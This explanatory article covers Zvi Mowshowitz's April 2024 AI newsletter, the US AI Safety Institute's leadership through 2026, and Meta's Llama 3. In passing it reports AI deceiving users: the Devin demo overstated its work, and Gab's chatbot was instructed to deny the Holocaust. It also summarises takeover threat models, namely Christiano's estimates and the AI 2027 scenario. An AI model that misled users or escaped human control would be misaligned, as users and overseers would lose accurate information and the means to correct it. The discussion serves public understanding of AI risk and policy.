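# "AI #60: Oh the Humanity": Llama 3 and the Leadership of the US AI Safety Institute

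## The newsletter issue of 18 April 2024

"AI #60: Oh the Humanity" is the 18 April 2024 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news. Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, published it in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and on the forum LessWrong. The title is a pun on the Humane AI pin, a wearable gadget that reviewers had just panned. Two days earlier, the US Commerce Department had named new leaders for its AI Safety Institute. Mowshowitz briefly discussed the appointments in his section on regulation and judged the team well balanced. Meta released its Llama 3 models on the day the issue came out, but the issue does not discuss them. Mowshowitz reviewed them in a separate post, *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, before the next weekly issue on 25 April.

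Mowshowitz started the roundup in February 2023 and has kept the same format since. Each issue groups several dozen items under recurring headings, quoting other people's reactions before giving his own verdict. The policy heading, "The Quest for Sane Regulations", was still in use in *AI #156 Part 2*, nearly two years after the April 2024 issue. By 2026 he was writing more than five long posts a week, according to the show notes for *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with him.

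Zvi Mowshowitz is enthusiastic about present AI and wants more of what he calls "mundane utility", the everyday usefulness of chatbots. He also thinks that AI smarter than people could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. In the April issue he wrote that most people with this worry want restrictions on future frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and would leave existing systems mostly alone. In 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he told The Cognitive Revolution, in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, that he expected advanced AI modestly later than before but rated the danger higher.

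Much of his disagreement with companies such as Meta is about weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A developer with an open-weights policy publishes them for anyone to download, usually under a licence with some limits. Once the weights are public, other people can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further to change how it behaves.

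The US AI Safety Institute is a Commerce Department body for testing advanced AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set up the institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

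### The contents in order

Mowshowitz opens with uses of language models, including a project in Mali to write schoolbooks in local languages, and then turns to their failures. The economist Tyler Cowen had found that models could rarely name three famous people born on the same day of the same year, usually matching the day but not the year. The issue later covers an updated GPT-4, which scored 49% on a set of hard science questions in OpenAI's own test and 46.5% in a test by the research group Epoch AI.

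The issue discusses open weights most plainly in its section on image generation. Stability AI, a British developer, had described its Stable Diffusion 3 image model as safe while planning to publish the weights. Mowshowitz objected to the word "safe" because users would quickly undo the safety training, though he did not call the release irresponsible and thought society could survive the resulting fakes. He praised Microsoft for holding back VASA-1, which generates realistic video of a talking face.

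Two items concern deception. A programmer on YouTube examined a demonstration of Devin, which its makers sold as an AI software engineer, and showed that it did not deliver what the client had asked for and spent much of its effort fixing bugs in its own code. The social network Gab had apparently instructed its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Mowshowitz also agreed with the software executive Aaron Levie about jobs. Levie argued that a department of 15 that becomes 50% more productive will seldom shrink to 10, because most companies have more useful work than they can fund. Mowshowitz expected this to hold only until AI could also do the new jobs.

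Shorter news items include a $6.4 billion federal subsidy for Samsung's chip factories in Texas and a reported error in the Chinchilla paper, an influential study of how to allocate training compute. The issue then covers regulation, podcasts and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the alignment section, he recommended a research agenda by Usman Anwar and more than 35 co-authors, who listed 18 foundational challenges in making language models safe. The number alarmed him. He wrote that researchers are in an awful position if they must solve 18 problems one at a time and cannot verify each solution, and he hoped that the problems overlap. The issue covers the departures from OpenAI near the end.

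### The Humane pin

Humane's pin had no screen and no apps. Wearers spoke to it, and it could project images onto their palms. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Marques Brownlee, one of the most popular technology reviewers on YouTube, called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed" in the title of his video.

Some people in the technology business thought this went too far. One critic complained that a reviewer with Brownlee's reach held "unconstrained power" over a young company. Mowshowitz called that complaint unhinged. He thought the review itself was exemplary, because Brownlee explained the faults, asked repeatedly why the pin did not connect to the owner's phone, and stressed that later versions might be good. The title was arguably a bit much, but Mowshowitz had scanned dozens of Brownlee's other titles and found nothing like it, and he thought a reviewer who rarely used such language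 was entitled to use it when he meant it. He said that companies are killed by terrible products rather than bad reviews. He made one exception for independent video games on early release, where a few poor reviews can ruin a game's chances over faults that its makers fixed long ago.

Lazzaro's *The downfall of AI startup Humane reveals the perils* (2025) reports that Humane cut the pin's price to $499 in October 2024 and agreed in February 2025 to sell its assets to HP for $166 million, well short of the more than $240 million that investors had put in. Customers' existing pins stopped working at the end of that month. Lazzaro also cites a finding by The Verge that daily returns outpaced sales in the months after launch. This favours Mowshowitz's side of the argument, because a harsh title can scare off buyers, but the people who returned their pins had bought them anyway.

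### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI had just fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Mowshowitz thought the firings were very bad news whether or not the two had leaked anything.

A third researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned, and he said publicly that this was due to "losing confidence" that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He expected it soon. In November 2023 his median estimate was four years until AI could automate 99% of jobs, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 70%. The four years end in late 2027, so it is too early to check the jobs forecast.

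Mowshowitz was puzzled because these beliefs looked like reasons to stay. If AGI was a few years off and OpenAI was the most likely place for it, a worried researcher would seem to have more influence inside the company than anywhere else. He offered a guess that Kokotajlo had argued for changes, using the threat of leaving as leverage, and had lost. He saw one way Kokotajlo might do more good outside, by raising a loud public alarm about OpenAI.

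Kokotajlo did go public, though more about the whole industry than about one company. He founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

### The four senators' framework

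On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the Senate's working group on AI a proposal for federal oversight of frontier models. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, they presented it as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. The risks they named were the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons.

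The letter, which the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published in full, proposes rules for models that meet two conditions. A model would have to take more than 10^26 computing operations in total to train, and be either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big customers and verify their identities. Developers would notify the overseer before starting a training run and protect the model against theft. They would also need an evaluation and a licence before release. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one could be released only to vetted customers or for limited public use. The senators left open who the overseer should be and offered four options, including the Commerce Department,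 the Energy Department and a new agency.

Mowshowitz called this a reasonable place to start but listed several shortcomings. A very large model with a narrow purpose outside the listed fields would not be covered, and he feared that developers would exploit this gap. He also argued that the four weapons risks could not be the only grounds for deciding how widely to share a model, and that requiring a licence at release would be too late once models became dangerous even to train and test.

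Still, he wondered whether the narrow version might be enough. A model able to take control of the future could certainly carry out a cyberattack if someone connected it to the internet. On this argument, a developer who can guarantee that a model will not assist with cyberattacks must have it under control, and that control should carry over to other dangers. The last step is weak because the evaluation would test only whether safeguards stop the model from helping with four kinds of weapon. A model might reliably refuse a terrorist's request yet still act against its developer's wishes elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the control of advanced AI, raised a related objection in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It welcomed the effort but wanted the framework to cover loss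 of control as well as misuse, because autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well.

The senators, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor, turned the framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It kept the 10^26 threshold and counted an open-source release as a deployment, but softened the licence requirement. A new office in the Commerce Department would have 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended and he left the Senate. The legislative tracker CongressDocket (2024) lists no action after the referral to committee that day.

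Licensing proposals returned two years later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, from three members of the House, comes closest to addressing Mowshowitz's complaint about timing, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, and the institute could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

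In the same section, Mowshowitz answered Maxwell Tabarrok's essay "AI Regulation is Unsafe". Tabarrok argued from public choice economics, the study of how politicians and officials follow their own incentives. He held that governments are short-sighted and, judging by their record with nuclear power and environmental review, would make AI more dangerous, for instance through military competition. Mowshowitz accepted most of the history but objected that the argument would count against regulating anything at all, and that Tabarrok proposed no alternative. He added that leaving AI to private firms would not keep armies from using it, and that only an international agreement could do that.

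Their real disagreement is over what happens if light regulation fails to pass. Mowshowitz predicted that rules would come anyway, but later and with an alarmed public and the national security agencies in charge, which he thought would be worse. He urged libertarians to help write a minimal version while people sympathetic to their concerns were still drafting it. Events have partly borne him out. Congress passed no licensing law, yet Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing bill as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Tabarrok could fairly reply that government control without a statute is the sort of thing he warned about.

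### Amodei's interview with Ezra Klein

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company with safety as its stated purpose. Mowshowitz recommended Amodei's long interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, though it made him more pessimistic about Anthropic. Amodei expected very rapid progress, faster than Mowshowitz did, and acknowledged the dangers. But he repeatedly said that nobody could do much about the pace, because if one developer stopped, another would take its place. Mowshowitz replied, "not with that attitude". Other listeners had found the forecasts unhinged, while Mowshowitz thought Amodei was far too calm for someone who believed them.

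He concluded that Anthropic would mostly be another entrant in the race, though it would help by setting an example, being open about its expectations and doing its own alignment research. He expected it to stay unhelpful in politics and do little to widen the range of measures people were willing to discuss.

The first half of that judgement has held up fairly well. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whether or not its rivals did. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development, so the list is weaker evidence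 than its length suggests.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A company that cared only about its place in the race would not do this. But the effect on the race may be slight. Forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Mowshowitz had argued on The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that modest prudence might not be enough.

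Amodei's forecast about politics has proved less accurate. In the Klein interview he treated the pace of AI as something no company could change. By November 2026 he was publicly arguing that developers must slow it, and he had already slowed his own company's development by a few weeks.

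## The US AI Safety Institute's leaders, 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to do the Commerce Department's work under the president's new executive order on AI. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* describes the institute's job as research, testing and writing guidance on testing. The order also gave NIST tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and marking content as AI-generated. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 universities, unions, nonprofits and other organisations to help. In early April the Commerce Department announced a partnership with the institute's British counterpart.

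The institute cannot compel companies to cooperate. Its authority is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. A developer may decline to share a model, and if the institute finds something dangerous in one, it cannot legally block the release. The four senators' framework would have given a federal overseer the power to do so. The institute also started with little money. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set it up.

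In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its first chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

### The appointments of 16 April 2024

Raimondo added five people two months later. The duties and backgrounds below come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

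Mara Quintero Campbell became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. She came from another part of the Commerce Department, the Economic Development Administration, where she had managed internal operations for 300 staff and run large projects such as its COVID response. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was to shape the institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders. A social anthropologist, he had spent over a decade managing research programmes for the advanced research arms of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. At the time, he was directing the AI division of an institute at the University of Southern California.

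Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who writes on ethics and technology, took public service leave to become a senior adviser and bring in the views of civil society organisations. Mark Latonero became head of international engagement. He had worked on NIST's framework for managing AI risks before becoming deputy director of the White House office that coordinates federal AI policy, where he helped with Biden's executive order.

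The fifth appointee, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety and drew nearly all the attention. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people pick the better of two answers from a model, many times over. The developer trains a separate scoring model to predict their choices, then trains the original model to give answers that score well. Developers use the method to turn a system that only continues text into a chatbot that follows instructions and declines some requests.

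After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work on alignment. He also started a project there to test frontier models on behalf of outsiders. That project is now part of a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

At the institute, he was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for "capabilities of national security concern", and to advise on how to conduct such tests and reduce the risks found. None of his announced duties concerned human extinction, although his opinions on that subject dominated the coverage.

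### Christiano's estimates of catastrophe

Christiano had published those opinions a year earlier, in an April 2023 post called "My views on 'doom'". People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and the post answered several versions of that question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces the full breakdown and collects diagrams of it. "Powerful AI" here means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

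| Outcome | Estimate | What the estimate adds together |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build; 7% for smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% for takeover; 9% for mass death without one; 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

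The 46% estimate is by far the broadest, and it includes many futures in which most people survive. He thought that even a takeover would kill most of humanity only about half the time. The ten-year period starts when someone builds powerful AI, so none of the figures is a forecast for a particular calendar year.

He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% was related to his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

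Christiano's estimates also account for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. In the discussion under the post, he said that without any effort to avoid a takeover, he would raise his estimate of the chance that human-built systems take over from 15% to about 50%. Someone who thinks effort matters that much is not a fatalist and has an obvious reason to take a job testing models.

Press coverage left out much of this. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) referred to an "AI 'doomer'" in its headline and introduced Christiano as having once predicted a 50% chance that AI would end in doom for humanity. He had spoken of a "50/50 chance of doom" on a podcast in 2023, but further down, the article also quoted his estimate from the same podcast of a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The 50% corresponds to the broadest row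 of the table. A reader who took "doom" to mean extinction would infer more than double the chance of mass death that Christiano had given.

The headline was not absurd, though, because it is alarming for a government official to believe there is a one-in-five chance that most people die. A more careful article would still have had to report that belief.

### The reported staff revolt

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected arrival, citing at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the matter. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. The choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

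The substantive complaint was about Christiano's association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. Many of its members have come to see AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. Some staff feared that his ties to the movement and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of the movement also argue that its concern with existential risk draws attention away from harms that are measurable now, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary security flaws.

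Distrust of the institute's decisions predated Christiano's candidacy. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about its planned research grants, complaining that it lacked transparency and had not announced a competition for the money. The dispute centred on a possible grant to RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat also linked to effective altruism.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gave VentureBeat the main reply. Biden's order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Kaushik considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that. He also wrote on X that the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring, so people should celebrate a fast appointment. But he had some sympathy for the staff. NIST is known for methodical measurement, and he said it was now doing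 unfamiliar work, trying to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best scientists.

Christiano's record resolves part of the objection. He had helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and had started one of the leading projects for testing them, and few people had both qualifications. The worry about his objectivity remains, because someone who runs tests also helps decide which dangers to test for. The job description reduced that risk somewhat by directing him towards national security, where the government already had its own priorities.

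Mowshowitz doubted the story. During the week of the appointments, someone who very much wanted Christiano to get the job had told Mowshowitz that half the staff was threatening to walk out. He thought this probably showed how far an impression can spread when a journalist manages to "find two people who are mad". As he understood it, the rest of the team included Campbell, who was there to get things done, and Reich and Latonero, who came from the part of the field more concerned with ethics. He called the result "a well-balanced team".

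Mowshowitz shares Christiano's worry about existential risk, so he was not a neutral judge, and he gave no figures on staff opinion. But his suspicion fits VentureBeat's report. VentureBeat didn't report how many people were threatening to leave or name anyone who had resigned, and its two sources could have been speaking for dozens of colleagues or for almost no one else. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment the following month.

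### Testing agreements and a new name

In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* also lists an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the institute did with the British government. The agreements gave the institute access that no law entitled it to, but they also gave the companies being tested a say in the terms.

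Kelly left in February 2025, a year after her appointment and a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order, and Insurance Journal reported that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear. Kelly wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was bright.

For a while the institute's survival was uncertain. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting federal jobs, and most of the institute's employees were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported in March that the institute had so far escaped the cuts, thanks to resistance in Congress, general support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. Musk's own AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute.

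In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its mission changed along with its name, and The Next Web interpreted the removal of the word "safety" as a sign that the administration preferred light rules that would not hinder innovation. The institute continued to test models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the directions of the Commerce secretary and Trump's AI action plan. The institute therefore had agreements with more companies under Trump than under Biden, even though the Trump administration had at first played down safety.

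Later in May the Commerce Department deleted a webpage describing the agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. In June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit new models for review 30 days before release, again voluntarily. That month the administration also told the institute to pause its public reports on models while officials put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo also described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see.

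### Directors in 2026

The institute went through two directors between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lasted four days before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. Christiano had faced similar doubts about his associations two years earlier, but did not lose his job over them.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over in late April. He resigned about three months later, Axios reported in July. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, and one official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. If so, it is unclear why the department had no permanent successor ready.

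Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had taken office as director of NIST on 30 June, so he now had two demanding jobs that were both new to him. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still had not done so in November.

The vacancy matters more at the institute than it would at an agency with legal powers, which could keep enforcing its rules under a temporary leader. The institute has to persuade companies to share unreleased models, and it needs someone to defend it inside an administration divided over its role.

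### Reporting to the White House

By then the institute had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late September 2026 Trump had decided that artificial intelligence should be called "Super Intelligence", a change TechSpot covered in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

On 8 November an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that staff had left the institute and that it had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. The institute's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, although the United States has the leading AI companies. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

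Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke on condition of anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

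Critics of the arrangement fear that politics will influence judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House could alter or mute findings that displease the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest. Others see an opportunity, because an office with a tiny budget and no permanent head has little influence from inside NIST, and closer contact with the president might bring it prominence and perhaps funding.

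So far, more evidence supports the fear. Officials stopped the public reports in June, before anyone disclosed the reporting link. Without those reports, outsiders would struggle to notice if someone softened a finding. The hoped-for money had not appeared by November. It could still come, and a better-funded institute with less independence might do more useful testing than the present one, though the public would have to take the results on trust.

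### Christiano and the OpenAI board

In September 2026, nearly two and a half years after his appointment, Christiano was still at the institute, but as senior technical adviser rather than head of AI safety. That month the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

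Christiano kept his government post but agreed to recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Otherwise he would have had a glaring conflict of interest, since the institute tests OpenAI's models and those of its competitors. As a result, the institute can no longer use him for the work Raimondo hired him to do.

His view of the danger had become more urgent. In 2023 he had expected a takeover, if one came, to follow several periods of acceleration in AI development rather than one extremely fast transformation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", because AI might soon do all AI research itself. Each improvement would then make the automated researchers better and more numerous, which would speed up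 further improvements. OpenAI had predicted that this might happen within 18 months. Christiano was very unsure, and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it did what was needed, and he said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices. He asked people to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The institute's reports on models could have helped with that, but it was no longer publishing them.

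## Meta's release of Llama 3

On 18 April 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released a new language model called Llama 3 in two sizes, one with 8 billion parameters (the model's individual weights) and one with 70 billion. Each size came in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which answers questions and follows requests (Meta, 2024). Both sizes handle only text, and Meta intended them for use in English. They can take in 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or about 6,000 English words, which was already short for 2024.

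Meta also previewed a model with more than 400 billion parameters that was still in training. It added Llama 3 to Meta AI, the assistant in its apps, on the same day.

### The licence

Anyone who accepts Meta's licence may download, run, modify and redistribute the models for free, including for commercial use. The main exception is that a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release must ask for permission, which Meta can refuse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview released the same day as the models that the limit was there to make cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon share their revenue if they resold the model.

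The licence also bans using the models or their output to improve any other large language model, except Llama 3 and models derived from it, so a competitor may not train its own model on Llama 3's answers. An attached policy prohibits uses such as weapons development, malware and fraud. Anyone who breaks these terms can lose their licence and must then delete the files, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing the deletion.

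Meta calls the models open source. The usual definition of that term does not allow restrictions on who may use the software or for what, so "open weights" is more accurate.

### How Meta built the models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published that July, divides model development into two stages. In pre-training, the developer trains a model on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, using an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions and behave as people prefer.

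Before pre-training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review* (Willison, 2024) reports that Llama 3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 in Llama 2. Because the larger vocabulary includes more whole words, the model has up to 15% fewer tokens to process for the same text.

Meta also used grouped-query attention in both sizes. As a language model generates text, many parallel components called attention heads retrieve stored information about earlier tokens. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of stored information, which saves memory and time. Together with the new tokenizer, this let the 8B model run about as efficiently as Llama 2's 7B model despite having a billion more parameters.

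Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, seven times as much text as for Llama 2 and with four times as much code. Zuckerberg told Patel that training on code had turned out to improve reasoning on other subjects. Meta used simple rules to remove low-quality pages, filtered out sexual material and deleted passages that had the same meaning as others. It also trained classifiers to predict text quality, using examples that Llama 2 had labelled.

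Post-training combined four methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example prompts paired with good answers.
- In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and only the best ones go into further training.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common way of training against a scoring model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Christiano worked on at OpenAI.
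- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers that people have ranked and makes the preferred one more likely, without a scoring model.

Meta found that training the model on ranked answers also improved its reasoning and coding. Given a hard question, the model would sometimes write out the correct reasoning but fail to choose it over worse attempts. The training taught it to choose better.

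### Training compute and the Chinchilla rule

A model's training compute depends mainly on its number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens it trains on (D):

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. For the 8B model, 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens gives about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or FLOP. The 70B model comes to about 6.3 × 10^24, about a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold in the four senators' framework.

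Meta's hardware figures are consistent with this. The model card, a fact sheet released with the weights, lists 1.3 million hours of processor time for the 8B model and 6.4 million for the 70B. Each processor would then have averaged about 150 trillion operations a second on the small model and 270 trillion on the large one. Both averages are believable, since Meta's best rate was just over 400 trillion.

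The amount of text Meta used for such a small model surprised people. Meta trained the 8B model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, while the usual advice, from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, was 20. A larger model learns more from each token, but each token takes more compute to process, so the same training compute covers less text. After training over 400 models, the DeepMind researchers concluded that model size and data should grow in proportion. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

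Meta estimated the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data for its 8B model at about 200 billion tokens. It trained the model on 75 times that much, and it was still improving. Meta trained the 70B model on roughly ten times its optimal amount. Training Chinchilla took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, according to irhum's *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, so Meta used about a quarter more compute on its smallest Llama 3 model than DeepMind used on a model nearly nine times the size.

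By coincidence, Epoch AI had published a correction to the Chinchilla paper the day before. This was the reported error that Mowshowitz's issue mentioned. The DeepMind team had estimated the best ratio in three ways, and in the third they fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. DeepMind's fitted values implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods gave about 20.

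In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from one of the original paper's charts, reading each model's size, compute and loss from the position and colour of its dot. They fitted the formula to 240 of these points and got about 20 tokens per parameter.

The DeepMind authors confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. This also explained the paper's implausibly narrow margins of error, which would have required some 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably distorted the formula's predictions.

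So the correction strengthened the rule of 20 by removing the one result that disagreed with it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, that the Chinchilla paper was ambiguous about the sizes of its models by as much as 15.2%, but that the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. Researchers are still arguing about how to fit such formulas, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a March 2026 critique of DeepMind's second method.

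### Why Meta trained a small model for so long

Interconnects' *Llama 3* described Meta's approach as going completely against the idea of Chinchilla-optimal training, but that idea covers only how to get the best model for a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed out that it also doesn't establish how far a model can improve with more data, according to The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*.

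Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model a quarter of the size takes about a quarter of the compute to run. By a rough estimate from the corrected formula, the 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens should have about the same loss as a Chinchilla-optimal model with 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens. The larger model would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a fifth of what Meta used for the 8B model, but it would take about four times as much compute to run.

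On these figures, the small model saves enough compute in use to make up for its extra training once it has processed about 12 trillion tokens, or 24 billion chatbot exchanges, assuming 500 tokens per exchange. Zuckerberg told Patel that almost half the world used Meta's products, so that would take six or seven exchanges per user. The estimate is crude because DeepMind fitted the formula to different text and much shorter training runs, but Meta is so large that it could still save compute overall if the true number were several times higher. A small model also runs on cheaper hardware, which helps outside developers.

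Zuckerberg said Meta probably spent far more on running models, relative to training them, than most AI companies did. He had expected the 70B model to stop benefiting from more text, but "even by the end it was still learning". Meta stopped training anyway because it wanted the processors for experiments towards Llama 4.

### Test results in 2024

Meta's own tests showed large gains over Llama 2, which it had released the year before. All scores are percentages.

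| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
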